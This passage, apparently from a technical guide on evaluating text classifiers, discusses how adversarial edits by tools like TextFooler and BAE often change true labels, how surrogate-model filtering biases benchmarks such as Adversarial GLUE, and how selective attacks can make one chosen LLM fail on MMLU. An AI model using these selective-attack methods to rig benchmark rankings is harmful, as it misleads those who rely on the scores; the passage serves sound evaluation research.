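Jin and colleagues checked whether TextFooler's changes preserved labels by having people label the original and altered versions of 100 inputs from each of two datasets. The two versions got the same label for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI items.

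Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, with 378 adults, nine attack programs and over 3,000 texts from three collections of reviews. Participants gave the recorded label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Since they disagreed with about 11% of the labels on the originals, the edits account for roughly 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered texts.

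The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler, close to that for the originals, but only 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, barely better than guessing between two labels. BAE and CLARE both blank out a word and have a language model fill the gap with one that fits the context. The new word can change the label, since "superb" and "dreadful" fit equally well in "The film was ___".

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers still gave a text its original label, but altering more words made the text less clear and more suspicious. Limiting the number of changes therefore helps a text look natural but doesn't protect its label.

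Automatic scores for similarity of meaning can also mislead. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also uses a language model to fill gaps. On a fact-checking dataset, it fooled a RoBERTa classifier practically every time, and its texts scored 0.84 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. Human evaluators read a sample of the attack's texts, nearly all of them aimed at that classifier, and judged that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

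Pressure to fool the classifier seems to be part of the reason altered inputs lose their labels. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) started with a paraphrasing model that seldom fooled the classifier but kept the correct label in every paraphrase that people checked. After further training to fool the classifier, the model succeeded about eight times as often, but only 59% of its paraphrases, of those checked, kept their label. The check was small, and the paper warns that such rates vary widely between studies because there is no standard way to measure them.

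Results for TextFooler vary widely. Jin and colleagues' readers agreed on 92% of its film reviews, while the raters in Xu and colleagues' study of one-word attacks accepted 69%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed, from four word-substitution methods, failed to preserve meaning. They calculated this range using probabilities based on people's judgements of individual word swaps, and preserving meaning is a stricter standard than preserving the label. A team building a new test set therefore has to measure how many of its own altered inputs keep their labels.

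### How Adversarial GLUE filtered its items

GLUE is a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents adversarial versions of five of these tasks: sentiment in film reviews, duplicate questions and three kinds of natural language inference. It uses 14 attack methods, five of which change words through typos or substitutions. Another five rephrase whole sentences or add distracting text, and the remaining four take items from collections that people wrote or generated from templates.

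The attacks that search for errors need a model to search against, and Wang and colleagues used three surrogates: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. They applied two automatic filters. The first kept only altered inputs that fooled all three surrogates, which may bias the set against models resembling them. The second limited word-level attacks to changing at most 15% of the words and, for sentence-level attacks, kept the texts with the highest automatic similarity scores.

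Five crowd workers labelled each of the remaining altered inputs. To qualify, a worker had to label at least 85% of 20 ordinary GLUE items correctly, which 70 of 100 candidates did for sentiment but only 33 did for MultiNLI. Wang and colleagues kept an input only if at least four of its five workers agreed on a label and that label matched the recorded one.

The final test set has 4,978 items, but only 3,218 of them went through this check. The other 1,760 contain added distractions or come from templates and human writers. Wang and colleagues treated these as valid, either by design or because earlier projects had checked them. That is reasonable for an item that only gains a random web address, but the human-written items are only as reliable as the earlier checks.

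Filtering sharply lowered the attacks' measured success rates. On the sentiment task, TextFooler's fell from 95.38% to 8.97%. According to the body of the paper, 60% to 80% of the examples dropped out because they failed to fool the other surrogates or changed too many words. The abstract says that around 90% of the examples that attack programs generate change the original meaning or mislead human annotators, but this is not the share that people rejected. Of every 100 successful TextFooler attacks on sentiment, about 64 failed to fool the other surrogates and 11 changed too many words. Readers saw the remaining 25 and rejected 16.

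An appendix gives the losses at each stage for the five word-level attacks, and the share that readers rejected can be calculated from these losses. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all successful attacks, averaged over the five.

| Task | Dropped by automatic filters | Rejected by readers | Kept | Readers' rejections as a share of what they saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 77.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 53% |
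| Inference (MultiNLI) | 80.8 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 71% |
| Inference (RTE) | 77.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 58% |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 82.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 70% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.7 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 68% |

Readers saw only about a fifth of the examples and rejected between 53% and 71% of those. On every task, they rejected more examples because they disagreed with each other about the label than because they agreed on a different one, so many of the rejected examples were ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

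The readers' rejection rates probably don't apply to the examples they didn't see. An edit that changes the correct label should change every competent model's answer, so requiring attacks to fool all three surrogates may have concentrated invalid items in the part that people read. The rates also depend on the kind of edit. On sentiment, readers rejected about 63% of the TextFooler items they saw, but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which mainly introduces typos.

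The voting rule can keep bad items and reject good ones. If an edit turns a review into gibberish and five readers each choose one of two labels at random, at least four will pick the recorded label in 6 of the 32 possible outcomes, so about 19% of such items pass. If each reader labels a valid item correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, the item fails 26% of the time. The qualified workers averaged 80.4% accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items, so some of the rejections on that task may be unrelated to the edits.

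A few doubtful items got through. One altered question replaces "influenced" with "infected" and reads "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?" The test set still labels it a duplicate of a question about who has had the greatest influence.

Wang and colleagues also report Fleiss's kappa, which measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

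If two labels are equally common, two people guessing will agree half the time, so annotators who agree on 75% of pairs of answers have a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If one label makes up 90% of the answers, chance agreement is 82%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. On the sentiment task, kappa rose from 0.26 before filtering to 0.52 afterwards. Some of that rise was inevitable because the filter removed the items on which people disagreed, so the figure before filtering is more informative about the attacks.

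### What wrong labels do to a score

If the labels are wrong at random, the damage is easy to calculate. Take a test with two classes, in which a classifier's true accuracy is a and a share e of the recorded labels is wrong. The test marks an answer correct if the classifier and the label are both right, which happens with probability a(1 − e). It also does so if both are wrong, since there are only two labels and they must then match. This has probability (1 − a)e. Adding the two gives:

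measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a

If 10% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.1), a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. A perfect classifier scores only 90%. But as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better classifier still scores higher on average, and anyone who knows e can work back from the score to the true accuracy.

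Errors that come from changes of meaning don't behave like this, because whether the label is wrong depends on the text, and so does the classifier's answer. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives a more general formula. For two classes, it adds one term:

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a − 2 × Cov

Cov is the covariance between the classifier's accuracy on an item and the chance that the item's label is wrong. It is positive if the classifier does better on the mislabelled items than on the rest, negative if it does worse, and zero if the label errors are random.

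Models A and B from the invented film-review test illustrate the effect the extra term can have. Here e is 0.2, and true accuracy means accuracy on all 1,000 texts with corrected labels.

| | True accuracy | Score if the 200 errors were random | Covariance | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which notices every changed verdict | 90% | 74% | 0.02 | 70% |
| Model B, which misses every changed verdict | 60% | 56% | −0.12 | 80% |

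Random errors would have shrunk A's lead from 30 points to 18, but the errors from changed meanings put A 10 points behind. That deficit would remain in a larger test set made the same way, and knowing e would not be enough to correct it.

Wrong labels can also come from the original data, since every altered version inherits the label of its original. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average error rate of 3.3% across ten commonly used datasets. It argues that rates above 20% probably come from faults in the labelling instructions rather than careless annotators. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a human check of suspect labels, which found mainly systematic rather than random mislabelling.

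### A checking procedure

1. Write down the labelling rule and check the originals against it. A clinic would have to decide, for example, whether "urgent" means that a doctor should see the patient today or this week. Remove any original whose label is doubtful before altering it.

2. Mix altered inputs with unaltered ones and ask readers to label each text. They should see it alone, without the recorded label or any model's answer, and no reader should see two versions of the same text. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each participant five altered texts and five unrelated originals. If meaning matters as well as the label, ask about it afterwards with both versions side by side. Morris and colleagues advise against asking how "similar" the two are, because people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words.

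3. Choose readers who can do the task, and keep checking that they are doing it. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) began with a quiz of ten questions, admitted workers who got at least 80% right, and hid one more question with a known answer on every later page of ten. For the triage classifier, the readers should be nurses.

4. Give readers a way to say that they can't tell. In *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, five workers rated each sampled text from 1 to 5, and the label counted as preserved only if the median fell on the correct side of 3. A meaningless text can then land in the middle, whereas a forced choice between two labels would let some such texts through by luck.

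5. Check the items that the classifier got right as well as its failures. If the film-review team had checked only Model B's 200 failures, it would have found them all valid and left the reported rate at 20%, because the mislabelled items were among B's apparent successes.

6. If there are too many items for people to read, check a random sample from each attack method and report its size. *LBA* (2026) had ten volunteers label 50 altered texts per attack and dataset. If 45 out of 50 keep their label, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. With 360 out of 400, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%. A sample can estimate the error rate, but the wrong labels outside it stay in the test set.

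7. Keep an item if at least four of five readers choose the recorded label. If at least four choose the same different label, the item can move to a contrast set with its new label. If readers disagree, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) suggests either discarding the item or asking models to predict the spread of labels that trustworthy annotators give.

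8. Publish the number of items lost at each stage and the reason, as Wang and colleagues did in their appendix.

Language models can reduce the work by flagging suspect labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used them this way on fact-checking datasets, and the researchers then judged the flagged examples themselves. At first they agreed with one another on only 52.4% of these, so they added another round of annotation and put the ambiguous examples in a separate dataset. Models are less useful for settling ambiguous examples. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found, in tasks from 14 political science studies, that LLMs agree with people less often where people disagree among themselves.

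When a model's answer differs from the label, the label may be wrong, even if the input hasn't been altered. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), two reviewers relabelled 200 documents without seeing the benchmark's labels or the model's answers. The model's answers had differed from the benchmark's labels on 25 of them. After a second look at the doubtful cases, the reviewers attributed 15 of the 25 to benchmark errors and 10 to model errors.

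Once the set is final, new readers should label both the altered inputs and their originals, with each reader seeing only one version of any text. Their accuracy gives a human score to compare with the models' scores. The readers who filtered the set can't provide this score. Wang and colleagues calculated "human accuracy" by picking one of the five annotators' answers at random and comparing it with the majority answer. Since an item stayed in the set only if at least four of the five agreed, the expected result is at least 80%, however hard the items are for other readers.

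Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones, a robustness gap of 17 points. A classifier that fell from 93% to 76% on the same texts would have about the same gap, and unclear texts or wrong labels could explain the fall. If new readers still scored 89% on a properly filtered set of altered texts but the classifier fell to 76%, brittleness would be the more likely explanation.

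## Choosing which model the examples are built to defeat

A test set can compare models unfairly even if every label is correct. Programs that search for damaging edits and people who write deceptive items both need a model to try to defeat, called the *surrogate model*. If the test builder keeps only the items that the surrogate got wrong, the surrogate will do badly on the finished set however good it is.

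Suppose classifiers A and B each misclassify 200 of 1,000 candidate items, and their errors are independent. Both are 80% accurate. The test builder keeps only the 200 items that A got wrong, so A scores 0%. B misclassifies a fifth of those items, or 40, and scores 80%. If the builder had instead kept only the items that B got wrong, B would score 0% and A would score 80%.

Real classifiers tend to share errors, because some items are hard for any model and most models learn from similar data. If B errs on 40% of A's failures, it scores 60%. The gap is smaller, but it still comes entirely from the selection. In general:

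B's score = 1 − P(B errs | A errs)

B's score therefore depends on how many of A's errors it shares, and only indirectly on how many errors it makes overall. A close relative of A that shares 80% of A's errors would score 20%, although it may also be 80% accurate on the candidates. A third classifier that errs on 300 of the 1,000 candidates, independently of A, would score 70%, higher than the relative despite being less accurate on the candidates.

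For example, people wrote the first round of Adversarial NLI to fool BERT-Large. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) notes that BERT-Large gets the entire first-round test set wrong "by design". On the round's development items, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports that BERT-Large gave the correct label an average probability of 0.10 to 0.13, depending on the type of item, while DistilBERT, a much smaller relative, gave it 0.17 to 0.24. This difference is no reason to think DistilBERT is better at inference.

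### Filtering the same data with 18 models

To find out how much the choice of surrogate matters, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered the same test data with many different models. They used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items from a dataset. It doesn't alter any text, so any change in the models' scores comes from selection alone. With their settings for MultiNLI, it works like this:

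1. Fine-tune the filtering model on a tenth of the training examples, and use it to turn every training and test item into a vector.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on the vectors, each on a different random sample of 50,000 training items.
3. Have all 64 predict the label of every test item. Remove an item if at least 48 of them, or 75%, get it right.
4. Remove up to 10,000 of the most predictable training items by the same rule, then go back to step 2 with the rest. Stop after a round that removes fewer than 10,000.

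Phang and colleagues adapted the algorithm so that the simple classifiers never train on test items. In most cases, the adapted algorithm removed over half of the test items in the first round.

They ran the procedure with 18 pretrained models, mostly encoders, the largest of which had about 1.5 billion parameters. Besides MultiNLI, they used SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then fine-tuned all 18 models again, this time on the full training data, and tested each one on the items left by each filter, which gave 324 combinations per dataset.

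Filtering with a stronger model generally left harder items. On the unfiltered MultiNLI items, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, and most models stayed well above chance.

The weakest models, by contrast, scored slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak filter removes the items on which the shortcuts work and keeps those on which they fail, so similar models do worse than chance. A strong filter also removes many of the items on which the shortcuts fail, because it can solve them.

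The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to another. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the models that were best on the unfiltered data still tended to rank near the top. On MultiNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled the ranking. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this is noise. When 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places.

When models were tested on items filtered by the pretrained model they were built on, all but the weakest ranked several places lower than on the full test set, and the weakest had no room to fall. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because random movement would have pushed some models up and none rose.

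This penalty can apply even when the tested model shares only its pretraining with the filter, as in Phang and colleagues' experiments, where the tested models were fine-tuned separately. A test builder who attacks one fine-tuned RoBERTa may therefore put every other classifier made from RoBERTa at a disadvantage.

The surviving items also had less reliable labels. Five people had labelled each item in the MultiNLI and SNLI test data. Their average agreement on MultiNLI fell from 88.5% before filtering to 73.2% on the items that survived the strongest filter. On SNLI, it fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. Agreement on the items removed in the first round was around 90%, whichever model did the filtering.

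A filter that removes items the model gets right tends to keep those with wrong labels, as does a search for damaging edits. Suppose 300 of 10,000 items have wrong labels. The filter removes 90% of the correctly labelled items but only 10% of the mislabelled ones, because the model's predictions seldom match the wrong labels. That leaves 970 good items and 270 bad ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 22%. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell how many of their low-agreement items were mislabelled, ambiguous or merely difficult, but in each case the comparison between models depends on the items people disagreed about most.

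They suggest filtering with several different models, which should reduce the penalty on any one of them. This would take more computation and wouldn't solve the problem with labels, because every filtering model selected items that people disagreed about. Their study left out decoder-only LLMs such as GPT-3, so although it gives good reason to expect a surrogate penalty when comparing an encoder with an LLM, it doesn't provide an estimate of the penalty's size.

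### Items written to fool one model

Phang and colleagues found a similar but less certain pattern in human-written data. They fine-tuned the 18 models on SNLI and MultiNLI, but not Adversarial NLI, then tested them on its three rounds. On the first round, about half the models scored at chance, and the stronger ones did much better. On the second and third, most models scored at chance, except for the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, which the writers had targeted in both of those rounds, scored well below chance.

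A score below chance is a warning that the test items may have been chosen to defeat a similar model. A model that finds items too difficult should do about as well as guessing. To do worse, it has to prefer wrong answers, which can happen when items were chosen because a similar model preferred those answers. The later rounds of *Adversarial NLI* targeted a group of RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. *Adversarial NLI* takes the group's below-chance scores as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses of that class of model, not just of one copy.

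AdversarialQA, a question-answering dataset, allows a slightly cleaner comparison because its writers produced separate sets against three models: an older network called BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Sets written against stronger models were harder for nearly every model, and again somewhat harder for the model they targeted. But Phang and colleagues included only two of the three targets among their 18 models, so they draw no firm conclusion about the size of the penalty in human-written data.

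Kiela and colleagues, whose Dynabench platform collects such items, were less worried. They thought dependence on the target model was not yet a big problem, because results on Adversarial NLI didn't differ dramatically between models. They still planned for it by targeting two models with different architectures in the fourth round. They also advised testing on every round and on good ordinary data, since writers who concentrate on the latest model's weaknesses may stop testing for older weaknesses.

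The two positions are compatible, because the items can be hard for every model and hardest for the target. That extra difficulty for the target is acceptable in a test that only checks whether current models have a weakness, but not in one used to rank the target against a rival.

### Reading the Adversarial GLUE scores

Adversarial GLUE is often cited as evidence about which models are robust. Wang and colleagues built its automatically altered items against BERT and RoBERTa surrogates and kept only the items that fooled every surrogate. The table gives the scores published in 2021, in percent and averaged over the five tasks, for models fine-tuned on the ordinary training data.

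| Model | Ordinary GLUE | Adversarial GLUE | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5-Large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT scored almost the same on ordinary GLUE, but ALBERT scored nine points higher on the adversarial version. T5 went from one point behind RoBERTa to nearly seven ahead. Either the test penalizes surrogates, the models its examples were built to defeat, or ALBERT and T5 are more robust than RoBERTa, and we can't tell which from these scores. BERT's last place is also ambiguous, because BERT was the weakest model on ordinary GLUE too.

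Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could top their leaderboard just by making different errors from the surrogates. They answer that careful selection solves this problem, citing ELECTRA, which wasn't a surrogate but still had a lower average than RoBERTa. They conclude that the items exposed weaknesses common to models of different designs.

ELECTRA's score shows that the items could defeat a model they weren't built to defeat, but it doesn't rule out that the selection lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's scores. In the example of the invented classifiers, B might score 10% on the items A failed because B is very fragile, and selecting those items would still have lowered A's score.

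The result also does not hold on every task. ELECTRA fell well behind RoBERTa on the two inference tasks, MultiNLI and RTE, but matched or beat it on the other three. On those three, ELECTRA averaged 56.0% and RoBERTa 53.5%.

ELECTRA scored below chance on the inference tasks, with 15% and 20% on the two parts of MultiNLI, which has three labels, and 23% on RTE, which has two. It had scored about 90% on the ordinary versions of both. Perhaps it shared some shortcut with the surrogates, or perhaps something went wrong in those two tests. Either way, one model's low scores on two tasks are weak evidence that the set is fair to all models.

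The set also includes 193 items from Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. On these, BERT scored 13.5% and RoBERTa 16.6%, the two lowest scores among the six models in the table. T5 was barely higher at 17.1%, DeBERTa scored 22.8%, and ELECTRA and ALBERT both scored 26.9%. The order fits a surrogate penalty, where models score lower on examples built to defeat them, but with so few items the small differences mean little.

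Wang and colleagues tested copies of BERT and RoBERTa that they had fine-tuned with different random seeds from the surrogates. The surrogates themselves would probably have scored even lower.

### Making one chosen model fail

A surrogate penalty is usually accidental, but it can also be deliberate. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) altered questions so that one chosen LLM would fail while others still answered correctly. They used 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, and three open LLMs of similar size. On the original questions, Qwen2-7B scored 74%, Llama-3.1-8B 69% and Mistral-7B 59%.

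The first experiments used two ordinary attacks, BAE, which changes words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters. Neither was designed to spare the models it wasn't targeting, but BAE still changed the ranking when it targeted Qwen2. Qwen2 dropped 22 points to 52%, Llama dropped to 60% and Mistral to 51%, which took Qwen2 from a clear first place to within a point of last.

Across the two ordinary attacks and three targets that Dubrovsky and colleagues tested, the target lost between 6.5 and 13.5 points more than the average of the other two models. They describe this selectivity as low, but it seems large enough to matter.

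They then added a rule to the search that accepted an edit only if the target answered wrongly and the other models answered correctly. With Mistral as the target, BAE lowered its score from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%. The rule also worked within a family of models. Edits aimed at Qwen2-7B lowered its score from 74% to 58% and raised the score of the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B from 58% to 62%. The smaller model would therefore look better to a reader who saw only the altered questions.

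The added rule also removes some invalid edits that an ordinary attack would keep. In the human checks described earlier, BAE often changed the correct answer to a question. If two other models still give the recorded answer after the edit, that answer is probably still correct.

Rewriting whole questions had a smaller effect. Dubrovsky and colleagues trained another LLM to paraphrase questions so that Qwen2.5-7B would answer them incorrectly. After three rounds of training the paraphrasing model, Qwen's score fell from 81% to 71%, while the other models' scores changed less. When they relaxed the requirement that other models' answers stay the same, the paraphrases often drifted away from the original meaning.

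These models were all small prompted LLMs answering exam questions. With 285 questions, a three-point difference is only eight or nine answers. But the experiments show that someone who controls the edits can change the ranking, and that the altered questions needn't look suspicious to a reader who doesn't know how they were chosen.

Choosing items from an unaltered benchmark carries the same risk. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) presents a method for shrinking benchmarks by picking prompts that differ from one another, and warns that a user could keep adjusting the method's settings until the subset favoured a particular LLM. It recommends fixing and publishing the settings before evaluating any model. For an adversarial test set, these would include the surrogate, its training data and random seed, the attack program, and the rule for keeping items.

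### A fixed set or a fresh attack on each model

Every test set discussed so far in this section is a *fixed set*, which gives every model the same items and measures performance on those particular texts. An *adaptive attack* instead runs the search again for each model tested, to measure how well the model handles the worst edits the search can find for it.

Testing a model on a fixed set of adversarial examples and attacking it afresh can give very different results. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, attacked it with TextFooler and saved the altered reviews as a fixed set. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and tested the new copies on the saved reviews and under a fresh attack. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

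| Reviews | Model | Original inputs | Fixed set | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (SST-2) | BERT, the surrogate | 92.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| | New seed, first copy | 91.1 | 45.4 | 3.5 |
| | New seed, second copy | 90.9 | 45.8 | 3.0 |
| Long (IMDB) | BERT, the surrogate | 97.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | New seed, first copy | 96.7 | 76.6 | 1.6 |
| | New seed, second copy | 97.1 | 76.2 | 2.5 |

On the long reviews, a new seed appeared to raise BERT's accuracy under attack from 3.5% to more than 76%, but fresh attacks showed that the new copies were no more robust than the first. The same was true of RoBERTa, and of both models under PWWS, another program that substitutes synonyms.

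If a developer builds a fixed set of examples to defeat last month's classifier, then retrains the classifier with a new method and tests it on the same set, the score will rise a lot even if the method did nothing. Si and colleagues found that researchers often didn't state whether they had used a fixed set or attacked each model afresh, and they had to email some of them to ask. They recommend generating new attacks against each model to judge how well it withstands an attacker who targets it.

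For comparing two models, however, fresh attacks have problems of their own:

- **The items differ.** Readers can check the labels of a fixed set once. With fresh attacks, each model has its own altered texts, and a more robust model may have a larger share of invalid ones, so readers have to check each model's texts separately.
- **The search may suit one model better.** If one model returns confidence scores and the other only labels, the second may seem robust because a program such as TextFooler was working blind.
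- **It takes many queries.** Even with BERT-sized models, Si and colleagues found it far too slow to attack all 25,000 long reviews, so they used 488. A large model costs more per query, and a team that cuts the number of attempts to save money will make that model look stronger.

A failed search on any model doesn't prove that no damaging edit exists. A fair comparison of two models requires at least the same limits on edits and queries for both.

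The choice also depends on who might alter the inputs. A spammer who can send test messages to a filter can run an adaptive attack, so the filter's developers should run one too. A spammer who can't reach the filter might prepare messages against a public model and hope that they *transfer*, meaning that they also fool the filter. A fixed set built against that public model reasonably imitates this attack. Patients writing to a clinic aren't looking for messages that fool a classifier, so a fixed set of realistic messages, written without reference to any model's errors, is a better test than either of these attacks.

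Researchers can often test classifiers both on a fixed set of altered texts and by attacking each classifier directly. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) did both for a type of classifier that compares each text with learned typical examples. The altered texts in its fixed set came from attacks on other models.

### Testing every model on every set

The most direct way to expose a surrogate penalty is to build one set against each model in the comparison, using the same originals, attack, limits and label checks, and then test every model on every set. The scores form a cross-table. Phang and colleagues' 18-by-18 grid was a large version of this, but two models need only two sets and four scores.

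Each set should contain one altered version of every original, including the originals on which the attack failed. If the team kept only the successful attacks, every model would score zero on its own set, and the table wouldn't show which model was harder to fool.

This invented example compares an encoder with a fine-tuned LLM on a test set built to defeat a third model.

| Model tested | Originals | Set built against the encoder | Set built against the LLM | Set built against a third model |
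|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 93% | 22% | 71% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 95% | 78% | 35% | 73% |

If the team used only the set built against the encoder, it would report that the LLM was 56 points more robust. Using only the set built against the LLM would reverse the result, with the encoder 36 points ahead. The table also gives three fairer comparisons. The LLM leads by 78% to 71% when each model faces the other's set, by 35% to 22% when each faces its own, and by nine points on the third model's set. The LLM therefore seems to be more robust by roughly 7 to 13 points.

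If the three comparisons had disagreed, the team could not have said which model was more robust in general, only which was more robust against each kind of attacker. The scores on the set built to defeat a model would matter most if attackers could query that model. Otherwise, the scores on the other sets would matter most.

If the third model is another encoder, its failures may overlap more with the encoder's than with the LLM's, and the set built against it will then favour the LLM. Using two outside models, one encoder and one LLM, would show whether the type matters. Adding a row for a copy of each model trained with a different seed would also help. If the encoder's copy scored 55% on the set built against the encoder, where the original scored 22%, much of the original's low score would be specific to one training run, and the LLM's lead on that set would shrink from 56 points to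 23.

A team that has to publish a single set can keep every item that at least one of the models it is comparing gets wrong. In the first example, where A and B each failed on 200 items and shared 40 of those failures, this leaves 360 items, and each model gets 160 right, or 44%. If A had failed on only 100 items and B on 200, with 50 in common, the set would have 250 items, and A would score 60% and B 20%. A still makes 100 fewer errors than B, because both models got all the discarded items right, so the percentages exaggerate how often the models fail but keep them in the same order.

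That fairness applies only to the models used in the selection. A model added later will have an advantage, because the team never looked for its failures. Kiela and colleagues accept this objection to their own method and suggest using a varied group of good models as a stand-in for future ones, but they say this isn't guaranteed to work.

Someone judging an existing benchmark can't build the cross-table from its published scores, but can check which models shaped the data and whether the ranking includes any of them or related models. Models from five families helped filter the items in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations. *JMedEthicBench* compares those families' average scores with those of three models from outside the families. It also examines whether the one tested model that had also filtered items scored higher than other models in its family.

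The comparison between families is hard to interpret because one family's models may simply be better. *JMedEthicBench* attributes the large difference it found to the strength of the Claude and GPT families, which is plausible, but the averages alone can't confirm it. Comparing models within the same family is more informative because it rules out differences between families, although these models also differ in ability. On an adversarial set, the model that shaped the data should instead score lower.

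If the surrogate is one of the models being compared, its score and those of closely related models should be marked with a note or left out of the ranking. Phang and colleagues also advise against using the surrogate's score to describe how difficult a set is. If a new model wins on a set built against an older model, testing the models on a few hundred checked items built against the winner would show whether it keeps its lead.

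## Computing and reporting the scores

Suppose a team has 500 original inputs and one altered version of each, with checked labels, built against a model outside the comparison. It runs an encoder and a fine-tuned LLM on all 1,000 texts. These invented counts show how many each model classified correctly:

| Model | Originals right | Altered versions right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 460 | 305 | 300 |
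| Fine-tuned LLM | 475 | 370 | 365 |

Researchers usually summarise such counts with one or more of three measures:

adversarial accuracy = altered inputs classified correctly / all altered inputs

robustness gap = accuracy on originals − adversarial accuracy

attack success rate = originals right but altered versions wrong / originals right

The encoder's adversarial accuracy is 305/500, or 61%. It scored 92% on the originals, so its robustness gap is 31 points. Of the 460 originals it had classified correctly, it misclassified the altered versions of 160, for an attack success rate of 160/460, or 34.8%. The LLM's adversarial accuracy is 74%, its gap is 21 points, and the attack success rate against it is 110/475, or 23.2%.

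Each model also correctly classified five altered inputs whose originals it had misclassified. These reversals raise adversarial accuracy and narrow the gap, but they don't affect the attack success rate.

### When the measures disagree

The LLM scores best on all three measures here, but a different model can score best on each. In the next invented comparison, no model correctly classifies an altered input if it misclassified the original.

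| Model | Accuracy on originals | Adversarial accuracy | Robustness gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | **76%** | 19 points | 20% |
| Y | 60% | 51% | **9 points** | 15% |
| Z | 80% | 70% | 10 points | **12.5%** |

Y has the smallest gap mainly because it had less accuracy to lose. A classifier that guessed at random would have a gap of about zero, so a report that gives the gap should always give the accuracy on the originals too.

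A clinic that wants to label as many oddly worded messages correctly as possible should choose X. The attack success rate is more useful to a spam team that wants to know what share of the messages it now blocks would get through if the spammer rewrote them.

This rate is a poor basis for comparing models unless the team recalculates it for both models on the originals that both got right. Otherwise the denominators differ, at 460 texts for the encoder and 475 for the LLM, and the texts that only the LLM got right may be unusually easy to disrupt.

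Studies also use the same name for different quantities. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) count an attack as successful whenever a detector labels it harmless, even if the detector would also have missed the unaltered version. Counting every misclassified altered input would give 39% for the encoder and 26% for the LLM. The success rate also rises with the number of attempts allowed. If each altered version of a text has an independent 20% chance of fooling a model, an attacker who can try five versions will succeed 67% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which AI system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable.

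### Comparing two models on the same items

The LLM's adversarial accuracy is 13 points higher than the encoder's, but some of that could be luck in which 500 items the team happened to use. Since both models classified the same altered inputs, the team can compare their answers item by item:

| | LLM right | LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder right | 260 | 45 |
| Encoder wrong | 110 | 85 |

Give each item a difference score d, which is +1 if only the LLM is right, −1 if only the encoder is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is (110 − 45)/500 = 0.13, the 13-point lead. Its variance is the average of d² minus the square of the average:

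variance = 155/500 − 0.13² = 0.293

The standard error measures how much the lead would typically vary between test sets of this size from the same source:

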